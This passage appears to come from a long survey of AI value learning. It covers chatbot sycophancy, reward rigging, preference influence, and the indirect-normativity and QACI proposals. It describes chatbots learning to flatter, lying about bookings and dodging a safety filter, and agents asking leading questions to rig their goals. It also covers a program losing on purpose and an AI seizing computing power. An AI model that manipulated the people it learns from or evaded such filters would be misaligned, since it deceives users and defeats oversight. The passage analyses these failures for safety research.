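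Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn something from the arguments and facts in a reply and allow for the usual amount of flattery, so flattery distorts a decision only when there is more of it than they expect. Consistent with this, the chats narrowed the gap between the two sides more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

In both studies, people who received more flattery stayed closer to their starting view, but the findings on what people want from a chatbot are harder to reconcile. The extra flattery in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made people rate the model as less useful and less enjoyable, and there were weak signs that it made them less keen to use the model again. One likely reason for the difference is that someone deciding how to invest wants information, while someone describing a quarrel may want to hear that they were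 right. The other is that the studies compared different levels of flattery, and people may prefer a moderately flattering chatbot to either a harsh or a gushing one. If so, training on approval would push a chatbot towards that middle level rather than towards ever more flattery.

Results from other tasks are mixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Conlon and Schwardmann cite work on this kind of task as evidence that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation. They also cite a 2025 study of four divisive political issues, in which standard models did not change people's attitudes but versions built to flatter or to disagree sometimes did.

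### Better raters

One response is to give the people and models that judge replies what they need to judge them well. Two results are encouraging. In the replication of Wen and colleagues' study, accuracy rose by 23 points once the reward model and the chatbot could both read the passages. In the original study, a model rewarded for actually being correct misled people less. Both results depend on someone knowing the right answer, which developers can arrange for a reading test but not for most value questions.

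Raters can still judge whether a reply is flattering. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in flattery, and the average ratings differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large gap. Developers could therefore ask raters how flattering a reply is, as well as which reply they prefer. But these chatbots were built to differ, and raters may find milder flattery harder to notice, especially when it is about their own behaviour. The experiment also did not include training a chatbot on the ratings, so it does not show how much flattery this would remove.

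Developers can also have someone other than the user rate the replies. A chatbot usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can't adapt its reply to that person's weaknesses. This prevents the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, but the chatbot can still learn habits that please nearly everyone. As micahcarroll notes, paid raters are like most people in favoring agreement, and they cannot see everything a chatbot has done.

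### Feedback from more than one source

When a chatbot is trained on two sources of feedback, one can cancel out the other's faults, but only if it has enough weight. Suppose the main reward signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 points below an honest one, while a signal based on thumbs-up ratings scores it 1 point above. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points lower overall. If it counts for 60%, the flattering reply scores 0.1 points higher. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes a shift of this kind, although the company did not publish how much weight it gave each signal.

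Williams and colleagues tried using another AI model as the second source. It removed conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked reliably, for two reasons.

In the therapy setting, the filter detected harmful conversations well. But among the conversations it let through, users rated the slightly more encouraging ones higher, and the chatbot became increasingly encouraging until the filter rejected nearly everything it produced. A filter that checked replies before users saw them would have stopped most of these replies. In the booking setting, the filter removed the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter mostly missed.

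### Training against flattery

Williams and colleagues also mixed examples of safe and unsafe replies into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the public tests of flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have believed the examples had worked. The examples dealt with harm in general, and ones written for these particular situations might have worked better.

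After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would change its training methods and its standing instructions to the model to reduce flattery. It also said it would test for flattery before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. These last two measures address the failure it described most clearly, which was trusting users' approval over its testers' doubts.

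Flattery seems to have persisted across companies' models without growing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these were about as flattering as the experiment's ordinary model, which clearly favoured the user's side, and newer models were no more flattering than older ones. The test covered only each model's first reply about an economic decision, so it could not detect flattery that appears later in a conversation or only with certain users.

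Under all of these measures, people still judge a reply after it has already affected them. Some researchers propose changing this directly, for example with decoupled approval, which asks for feedback on a different action from the one the system took. Others have worked out formal conditions under which a learner gains nothing by steering the feedback it receives.

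## An agent that learns its goal from a person and can steer the answers

Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Cake, or death!* describes an agent (a system that chooses actions to raise a score) that does not know whether it should give people cake or death. It can produce either one cake or three deaths. It scores one point per cake if cake is the right goal, or one point per death if death is the right goal, and nothing for the other outcome. The agent can ask its programmer which goal is right, and it adopts the answer.

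The best possible score is therefore 1 if the programmer says "cake" and 3 if the programmer says "death". Suppose the answer depends on how the question is worded. A neutral question gets the answer "death" 20% of the time, so the expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. A leading question gets that answer 90% of the time, so the expected score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8. An agent built to maximise its score on whatever goal it ends up with will ask the leading question, because it can score more on death, even though it had no bias towards death to begin with.

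The answers alone would not expose the problem. A learner that assumes the programmer is rational can fit every observation by concluding, absurdly, that the programmer values death when the question is worded one way and cake when it is worded the other.

An agent can also gain by not asking. Until it asks, Armstrong's agent treats the two goals as equally likely, so three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. If it can work out that the programmer would say "cake", it would score at most 1 point by asking, so it produces three deaths without asking. To prevent this, Armstrong proposes a rule that no action may predictably change how likely a goal is to be right. Under this rule, an agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" must already treat cake as the right goal. The leading question breaks the rule because it raises the expected probability of death from 20% to 90%.

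*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) traces this kind of manipulation to a conflict between following current values and learning new ones, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) developed the rule into a general theory of agents that act on a goal while still learning it. A reward function $R$ scores each complete history $h$, the list of everything the agent did and observed. A learning process assigns each reward function a probability $P(R \mid h)$ of being the right one after that history. The expected reward function, $e(h)$, is the average of the reward functions weighted by these probabilities.

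A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot shift the expected result of learning by choosing a different policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions):

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h) \quad \text{is the same for every } \pi$$

This must hold from every point in the history onwards, not just from the start.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on which world $\mu$ the agent is in, and the agent's experience only provides evidence about which world that is:

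$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The researchers' main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 points compared with 1 for medicine. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
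|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Banker or doctor with equal chance, each independently | Yes | No |
| The mother "banker" and the father "doctor", for certain | No | No |

If the parents always agree, the answer is settled before the child asks either one. But if the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

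When the parents answer independently, the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain that the right career is whichever one the chosen parent names. No single fact about that world can make both conclusions correct, so the process is not uninfluenceable.

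An agent can still seriously manipulate an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that learns from a coin toss whether it will play white or black, and gets a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program swaps the rewards and then tries to lose.

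Armstrong's earlier post, *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, describes a similar gap. The agent gets one attempt to produce either a cake or a death. One of the two tasks always succeeds and the other succeeds 10% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Its expected score is 0.275. If someone it trusts says the right task is the hard one, cake and death remain equally likely to be right, but the expected score falls to 0.05. An agent that can predict this remark, but takes it into account only after hearing it, can keep its expected score higher by avoiding the speaker.

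### How the two conditions are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the right goal is a fact about the world, the agent's actions can affect how much it learns about that goal, but not what it should expect to learn on average.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history and the same predictions about what the agent will observe. The two processes therefore lead to the same best policy.

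The case in which the parents answer independently illustrates the proof. Let $B$ be the banker's reward function and $D$ the doctor's. Before the child asks, the expected reward function is $\tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 D$. If the child hears "banker", it becomes $B$, a shift of $\tfrac12 B - \tfrac12 D$, and hearing "doctor" produces the opposite shift. Because the process is unriggable, the possible shifts after any question average to zero.

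The proof then treats a world as a list of the answers the agent would get to every question, including those it never asks. Each world's reward function is the starting one plus the shifts from all its answers. If both parents would say "banker", it is $\tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 D$ plus two shifts of $\tfrac12 B - \tfrac12 D$, which equals $\tfrac32 B - \tfrac12 D$. If they would disagree, the shifts cancel and leave $\tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 D$. A child who hears "banker" from the mother still doesn't know what the father would say, so the two remaining worlds are equally likely, and their reward functions average to $B$. The shifts from unasked questions always average to zero, so the new process matches the old one.

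The theorem shows that an agent with an unriggable process acts as if its goal were a fixed fact about the world, but that fact need not be anything a person chose. For example, the goal $\tfrac32 B - \tfrac12 D$ penalises success as a doctor, which neither parent asked for. The construction also keeps the best policy the same, so the chess program would still lose on purpose.

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse for every possible goal. Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child loses one point by asking the mother, whichever goal is right. Asking the father is then better for either goal, since it gives 10 points instead of 9 if the goal is to be a banker and 1 instead of 0 if it is to be a doctor. But the child compares the 9 points it would get as a banker after asking the mother with the 1 point it would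 get as a doctor after asking the father, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a choice, while any riggable one would under some reassignment of its reward functions.

### Converting a riggable process

Armstrong and colleagues explain their main remedy with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change its goal. If the instruction instead refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can put an easy goal in it. The remedy is to refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

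More generally, the designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$ and define the right goal as the one the agent would have learned by following it:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

This depends only on the world, so the new process is uninfluenceable. In the cake example, the default could be to ask the neutral question. Suppose any programmer who would say "death" to the neutral question would also say it to the leading one. The leading question still gets "death" 90% of the time, but the neutral question would have got the same answer in only 22% of those cases (20 out of 90). So even after hearing "death" in reply to the leading question, the agent does best by making a cake. The leading question is now worth 0.8 points and the neutral one is still worth 1.4, so the agent asks the neutral one.

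A second method adjusts the rewards after each action so that the process becomes unriggable. With the neutral question as the default, the agent's goal must average 0.8 points per cake and 0.2 per death. If the agent asks the leading question and hears "death", its goal becomes 0.7 points per cake and 0.3 per death. If it hears "cake", the goal becomes 1.7 points per cake and minus 0.7 per death. Weighted by how likely each answer is, these goals have the required average, and the leading question is now worth only 0.98 points. But the method can produce goals that nobody proposed, and the process may still be influenceable.

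The researchers tested the counterfactual method in a small grid. The father stood one step from the agent's starting square and the mother two steps away in the other direction. Money worth 10 points to a banker lay one step up, and a stethoscope worth 1 point to a doctor lay one step down. Every step cost 0.1 points. The ordinary agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, and gave both careers equal weight if it asked neither. For the counterfactual agent, the right career was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The researchers also used this standard to calculate the true scores:

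| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its score by its own goal | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
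| Either answer, but always the same | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent wasted four steps getting an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoided both parents because either would have given it the harder goal. The gap in the third row depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother's answer as correct. If they had chosen the father's, the agent would have been right to ask him.

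Designers of a real system would also have to choose a default, and the system would have to estimate what a person would have said under it, whereas the agent in the grid had only four possible pairs of answers to consider. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

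### When the person's preferences really change

The counterfactual method defines the right answer as the one a person would have given without the agent's interference. But people also change their minds for good reasons, sometimes because of something a system has shown them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant understands both requests perfectly, but it still has to choose which one to follow.

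Their formal model is called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, and the system takes an action $a_t$. The action can affect both states:

$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as beliefs, moods and preferences, because current methods of learning rewards cannot reliably separate them. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can have a high reward in one state and a low reward in another.

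The system influences the person if the person's later cognitive states differ from what they would have been had the system done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy under that objective influences the person. This definition of an incentive includes influence that is an accidental side effect, unlike definitions based on causal diagrams of incentives.

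In the model's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, and he believes them for as long as it keeps showing them. Bob now rates each step without them at 10 points and each step with them at −100. As a believer, he would rate each step with them at 100 and each step without them at −100. The best policy is never to show him conspiracy theories according to his present preferences, but always to show them according to the preferences he would have as a believer. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous because no policy is best under all the preferences the person could have.

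### Eight definitions of alignment

One natural objective scores each step by the preferences the person has at that moment. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone earns 30 points, while converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The system therefore converts him, although he objects at the start.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but fails in other cases. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer and convert him back if he starts to doubt. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences might encourage the unhealthy thoughts the client came in with.

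Using initial preferences does not even guarantee that the system will leave them unchanged. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to become a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, and he comes to hate being a poet. The system keeps him writing anyway because it is still scored by his initial preferences.

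Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In another of their examples, clickbait earns a high score at first but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations.

| Preferences that set the score | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Current: those the person has at each step | The system converts Bob if it has at least three steps |
| Final: those the person has at the end | The system converts Bob even if it has only one step |
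| Initial: those the person has at the start | It keeps a believer believing and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Those the person would have had without the system | It pushes Derek into poetry and serves clickbait |
| Current, with all influence forbidden | In most of the examples, it may only do nothing |
| Current, looking one step ahead | It serves clickbait and keeps a believer believing |
| One set that the designers choose as correct | Someone has to choose, and it may still push Derek into poetry |
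| All those the person could come to have | It often may only do nothing |

The last objective, Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the researchers' proposal. It permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. It then selects a permitted policy that no other permitted policy can improve on under one set of preferences without doing worse under another. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. But a single version that objects strongly enough can block any action, however much the others would gain.

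Some of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement roughly maximise current preferences, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF comes closer to maximising final preferences, because raters judge a reply after reading it. Building a reward model once and then training a system on it for long conversations resembles maximising initial preferences.

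These small, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but they do not show how often it would fail with real people or rule out a better ninth objective. Carroll and colleagues also make a more general argument. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but she is glad of it once she is exercising. The researchers give her the same numbers as Bob, so an objective that uses only those numbers must treat the two cases alike. The system will therefore either convert Bob or leave Diana on the couch. It would need information beyond those numbers to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

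A defender of current preferences could reply that if Bob's numbers are right, converting him really is best, and if that seems wrong, the numbers must be wrong. That reply assumes that a point for present Bob is worth the same as a point for Bob the believer, which philosophers dispute. Adjusting the numbers does not obviously help. If present Bob could protect himself by raising his objection from −100 to −1,000, the believer could raise his own score too, with no natural place to stop.

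### Which changes are legitimate

Treating all influence as harmful would rule out much of what people want from AI. A tutor that never changed how a student thinks would be useless, and people go to therapy hoping to change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that societies also shape preferences deliberately, for example by teaching children fairness or discouraging smoking. They argue that influence is unavoidable, since even the wording of a question can affect what a person prefers. They also argue that Carroll and colleagues' proposal would too often recommend doing nothing.

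They suggest letting a system improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limits conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another requires that the person not reject what happened when they look back at the end. If $J$ measures such conflict or regret over the whole interaction, the system may use only policies that keep $J$ below a threshold $\varepsilon$.

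Bob's case shows the weakness of the test of regret. The test uses the preferences he ends up with, and as a believer, he is glad that the system converted him. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to be well informed and protected from manipulation, so those requirements would have to exclude his case. Someone would still have to define manipulation and set the thresholds, and the proposal is a sketch that they have not tested on people.

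Another approach is to judge a change in values by how it came about. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Her example is two people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so the outcome cannot explain why only the second case seems wrong. Ammann's tentative answer is that the first person directed the process and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed course at any time.

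This test could separate Diana from Bob if she had signed up for the trainer and could switch it off, while Bob had no idea what the system was doing. But it leaves many cases unclear. Ammann finds it hard to classify someone who comes to love jazz because a recommender kept playing it. The person in the cult may have gone to the first meetings freely. The test can also be too strict, since someone may choose a treatment they cannot stop halfway and be glad of it both before and after.

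A log of answers rarely contains the information such a test needs. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study like the kidney experiment described earlier, with 404 people and three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Some seemed to consider fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear pattern. A person who considers fewer facts may have worked out what matters, or may be tired and taking a shortcut. The researchers conclude that choices alone are a poor guide to why people change their moral preferences.

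No AI was trying to persuade these participants. If a system could also affect the answers, its designer would have to tell the changes it caused from those caused by fatigue or honest reconsideration. The designer could avoid this by defining the goal as what the person valued at an earlier time, but the system would then disregard even a well-considered change of mind.

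## Proposals that record a person before the AI exists

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that researchers record a person before an AI starts running. The AI's goal would be whatever that person, as they were when recorded, would conclude given almost unlimited time to think, in a hypothetical situation where no AI is talking to them.

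The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean giving an AI a method for finding the right goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano believes his version was the first precisely defined goal that would not obviously have terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he does not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He also thought that a catastrophe might happen before philosophers worked out what is good, so it made sense to leave that work to someone with more time.

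### A person in a box with a computer

To define the person, researchers collect data such as brain scans and let $H$ be the shortest program that reproduces them:

$$H = \arg\min_{m}\ \big\{\, |m| \;:\; m \text{ reproduces every recorded observation} \,\big\}$$

Here $|m|$ is the length of program $m$. The formula specifies this program without anyone having to find it, just as "the smallest prime number with a trillion trillion digits" specifies a number nobody has ever written down.

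The person works with a computer, $T$, a mathematical idealisation with unlimited speed and memory. They think for as long as they want, then output a number $U$ between 0 and 1. The AI's only goal is to maximise $U$.

The AI can affect $U$ even though the definition refers only to old data and an imaginary computer. The person in the box can use the computer to simulate worlds like Earth, including the AI, and base the number on what the AI does there. If the AI would look after people, the simulated AI does so too, and the person outputs a high number. The AI therefore chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected value $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{the AI does } a]$, although it cannot send any signal into the box.

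The earlier proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants does not apply to this definition, because $H$ only has to behave like the person, and the person in the box works out what they want.

The proposal still needs $H$ to behave like the person in a situation nobody has ever been in. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a forum thread about what to call the proposal, Christiano argues that the delicacy of minds makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model of a brain soon makes predictions that the data contradict. That is a good reason to expect the model to be accurate in ordinary life. But two programs could agree on every scan from an ordinary month and disagree about what the person would do after 500 years with an all-powerful computer. As with other counterfactual answers, recorded data can't show which program is right.

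The researchers also have to decide whom to record, when, and which parts of the person's life to reproduce. One critic of the proposal gives the example of hunger, which makes people less generous but also helps them sympathise with others. A model that left out hunger might reach different conclusions from one that included it.

### Estimating the answer without computing it

No real machine could run $H$ and $T$ for as long as the definition requires, but the AI only has to estimate the result, just as someone can predict that a friend would condemn a burglary without simulating the friend's brain. Christiano argues that an AI able to reason as well as we can would know to avoid anything we expect $U$ to give a low value, such as torturing people. If it were unsure what the person would conclude, it could keep its options open and learn more.

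A participant in the 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong tested this argument with a modified definition, in which the researchers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain data. A hash is a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can recover the original in practice. The definition now begins by searching all possible data for the set that matches the hash, and it picks out the same person and the same $U$ as before. We could still guess that $U$ punishes torture, because we know where the hash came from, but an AI that had only the formula could not. Our ability to reason about $U$ therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI can.

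Christiano replied that the AI could notice that people are good at predicting each other, and borrow their methods or ask them. The critic answered that the AI would need a usable model of people before it could do either, and that nobody knows how to state a question about torture formally.

Progress since 2012 has weakened part of this objection. Language models learn much about human opinion from text, and the interview-based simulations described earlier predicted many of an individual's survey answers. A modern system would not have to derive human psychology from brain scans. It would still need to recognise that the person hidden in its formula is one of the people it has read about, and the hash example shows that it might not be able to tell this from the formula.

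An AI might also do harm while it is still working out its goal. More computing power would help it estimate $U$, so it might turn much of the world into computers before discovering that $U$ forbids this. Another participant thought that an AI clever enough to see the benefit of taking over the world would also see that it should do so without destroying anything the person might value, and was more worried that an AI with realistic computing power would not manage to do anything.

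### What would happen to the person

Several participants doubted that anyone would stay sane and well-intentioned in the box. One compared it to kidnapping someone and telling them to spend the rest of their life on a single moral question. After ten years, the prisoner might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite.

Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and could start by making their surroundings extremely pleasant. They could also create company by copying themselves or simulating other people. This answers the worry about loneliness but makes the person responsible for designing a society. Critics pointed out that early choices about that society could shape everything that followed, and that the person would have to keep their own values from drifting in the meantime. Someone who can create any pleasure might also put off the task forever.

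A conscientious person might refuse to use the computer as the proposal requires, because simulating worlds like Earth in full detail would create people who suffer. One participant argued that no moral person would run such simulations. But without them, it is hard to see how the person could take account of what the AI does.

There is also a technical risk that the person starts a program that never finishes, and so never outputs a number. Christiano suggested letting them safely run anything that takes less than, say, a million years. He did not want a permanent limit, because the person may eventually need longer calculations, so some risk remains.

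The person would also soon realise that they are hypothetical, since no real person has an infinitely powerful computer. Christiano raised this problem and admitted that the discovery would change his views on how much hypothetical people matter. A person who came to believe that they and their simulated companions mattered most could define $U$ so that the AI served them instead of anyone outside the simulation. Another participant raised the same worry by asking what would happen if people's real values turned out to be largely selfish.

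None of these arguments shows that the deliberation would fail, and Christiano's replies make some of the failures less likely. But the proposal depends on a guess about how a person would behave over a very long time in a situation that no experiment can reproduce.

### Can the AI still influence the answer?

The recording is finished before the AI exists, so the AI cannot flatter the person, choose their questions or show them its predictions. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, pointed out that the AI might still influence the person, because the person can predict what it will do.

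Suppose the person is choosing between a demanding goal, which rewards the AI only for building an excellent world, and an easy goal, which rewards it fully for a mediocre one. They simulate the AI and find that it would do nothing under the demanding goal but would build the mediocre world under the easy one. They may then settle for the easy goal, since a mediocre world is better than nothing. The AI would have obtained an easier goal without sending the person a message. Dai calls this acausal control, meaning that the AI affects the result through the person's prediction of it, without causing anything in the box. He came to see it as a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

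To prevent this, Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, proposed that the simulation should take no input from the AI and should produce its result "blindly". He also proposed that the people inside should not run a copy of the AI, for the same reason they should not run any other dangerous AI.

Applied without exception, however, this rule would make $U$ independent of the AI's behaviour, and the AI would have no reason to do anything. Nesov therefore distinguished between the score, which the AI should be able to affect by acting well, and the people who decide how to calculate it, whom the AI should not be able to affect. Those people could write down a complete scoring rule first and apply it to the AI's behaviour afterwards.

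Christiano expected the people inside the box to let the AI in once they were powerful enough to do so safely, because they would control it by examining it. They could even watch the AI reasoning about them before deciding its score. Nesov's order of events seems to block the route Dai described, if people can write a good rule without checking how the AI would respond to it. But nobody outside the box could enforce that order.

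Another comment in the discussion describes the arrangement as a trade. The people in the box control $U$, which is all the AI cares about, and in return the AI can act for them in the real world, where they have no power. This explains why the AI might serve people it never meets, but it also gives the AI bargaining power over them, which Nesov's rule is meant to take away.

The person could also go wrong without any influence from the AI. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* bases its central idea on the search in Christiano's proposal. Someone who searches every possible future for one that meets their criteria will find worlds that look wonderful but are terrible, and inspecting those worlds may draw them in. Choosing the highest-scoring of many chatbot replies carries the same risk, but the person in the box can search far more widely than any chatbot.

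### QACI

In 2022, Tamsin Leake proposed a scheme that needs no brain scans. Leake later founded Orthogonal, a European research organisation, to develop it. It is called the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, and it begins with something that really happens:

1. A program generates a large file of random characters and sends it to a person's computer.
2. The person opens the file, thinks about it for a day and sends back an answer.
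3. Once the answer arrives, the program starts the rest of the AI, which has done nothing until then. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have answered if the file had contained something else.

The person's actual answer hardly matters, because the actual file is noise. The file marks a place and time at which a different question could have reached them. Let $Q(q)$ be the answer they would have given if the file had contained $q$. The day ends before the AI starts, so the AI's outputs cannot affect the person during it.

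Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, presents the scheme as a conversation between characters from a Japanese animated series. One of them objects that the AI could pick a question that manipulates the person, much as Armstrong's agent asked a leading question in order to hear "death". The reply is that the AI does not write the questions. The designers choose the first one, such as a request for a good way to score actions, and each answer becomes the next question:

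$$q_1 = \text{the designers' request}, \qquad q_{n+1} = Q(q_n)$$

The chain stops when an answer begins with an agreed phrase followed by a formula, and the AI takes that formula as its goal. (If further thought no longer changed the answer, the chain would have reached a fixed point, an idea that Christiano has also used to define a person's considered judgement.)

Every link in the chain is the same person at the same starting point, who knows nothing about the other links except what is in the file. The file can include software as well as notes, so each link can build on earlier work. In the dialogue, the interval lasts about a week, so a chain of 5,000 links would contain 96 years of work. No version of the person would live through more than one week, which makes madness and boredom less of a problem than in Christiano's box. But each version depends on notes from the one before, so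 a persuasive mistake could be passed from link to link and grow.

A chain can also break if something happens to the person, such as being hit by a truck. If one query in a hundred fails, a chain of 1,000 queries has a 0.004% chance of finishing without a failure. Leake proposes letting the person arrange queries in a branching network, so that several versions of the person work on each step. If three versions work on each step, and a step fails only when all three fail, the chance of finishing rises to 99.9%. This calculation assumes that failures are independent. That may be reasonable for road accidents, but it is less so for errors of judgement, because all three versions are the same person and a note that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

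The person would know immediately that they were hypothetical, since a meaningful question could only appear in the hypothetical case. Leake thinks someone who understood the scheme could cope with this, because they would reason that the real world matters more than their own and use their answer to improve it. The designers would have to choose someone they were confident would react this way.

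They would also have to trust that person with everyone else's interests. In forum comments, Leake argues that the scheme can work with one person or a small group if they want everyone's values to count. The person also need not fix humanity's values forever, because they can ask for a world in which people keep reflecting and changing their minds. Those later changes would count only because the recorded person had asked for them.

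In the later version, the final formula scores actions instead of possible worlds. The AI outputs a single action, such as a command to run on a computer, and then stops. Leake expects that command to build and start a better AI. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano had defined utility as his own judgement of a world after idealised reflection. He was unsure whether scoring actions was a satisfactory substitute.

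The first AI would optimize only the score of its output. Leake accepts that it would take over the world for more computing power if it could, so the designers would have to seal it off from everything except its one output. A reader of the dialogue objected that an AI under so many constraints would probably need to be far more intelligent than people before it was useful, and preferred plans that start with a weak system and increase its abilities gradually. Supporters of QACI reply that scoring actions should let a weaker system output something more modest, such as written advice.

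### Finding the file in a model of the world

The goal refers to a particular file on a particular computer, and the designers want to express this entirely in mathematics, because they do not trust an AI to keep the meaning of words such as "computer" fixed as it learns. Leake and Persson treat the task as a search. The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe, each of which gives the complete state of the world at every moment. To find the file $b$ in a world-state $\omega$, it looks for a pair of programs, $f$ and $g$. Program $f$ separates the file from everything else, $\tau$, and program $g$ puts the world back together with any other file $b'$ of the same length:

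$$f(\omega) = (b, \tau), \qquad f\big(g(b', \tau)\big) = (b', \tau)$$

Suppose the whole world is the number 4071935528 and the file is 1935. Then $f$ returns 1935 and the six remaining digits, and $g$ can put 2222 where 1935 was to make 4072222528, the world in which the person received a different question.

The file must be enormous because a short one, such as four digits, would turn up by chance in many places. Gigabytes of random data are very unlikely to occur anywhere else unless someone copies them. Leake and Persson give more weight to pairs of programs that are short and fast, and to those for which the altered world has nearly the same past as the real one. Without a preference for short programs, $f$ could contain the file itself and "find" it anywhere.

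The answer is harder to find because nobody knows in advance what it will be, so each answer carries a signature of about 270 megabytes, which a deliberately slow procedure calculates from the question and answer. The AI searches for the signed answer that comes soonest after the question. The designers also give the AI two large collections of data, which may include a copy of Wikipedia, to help it identify the right world. They make one before the question and the other after it, but before the AI starts.

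The search can still go wrong. *QACI*, a post on this problem, distinguishes innocent errors from hostile ones. In an innocent error, the search might find a backup of the file that the person never opens. Changing the backup would not change what the person reads, so the supposed answer would be useless.

In a hostile error, an agent plants fake questions and answers that are easier to find than the real ones, and the AI would then take its goal from the fakes. The agent might be the AI itself, trying to get an easier goal, or a distant alien civilisation. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already discussed how other agents could interfere with a mathematical definition of a person. Requiring the question and answer to come before the AI rules out forgeries by the AI, but not those from elsewhere in the universe.

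Leake and Persson do not have the AI bet everything on the likeliest location. In the simplest version, it averages over all of them:

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_{h} w_h\, u_h(a)$$

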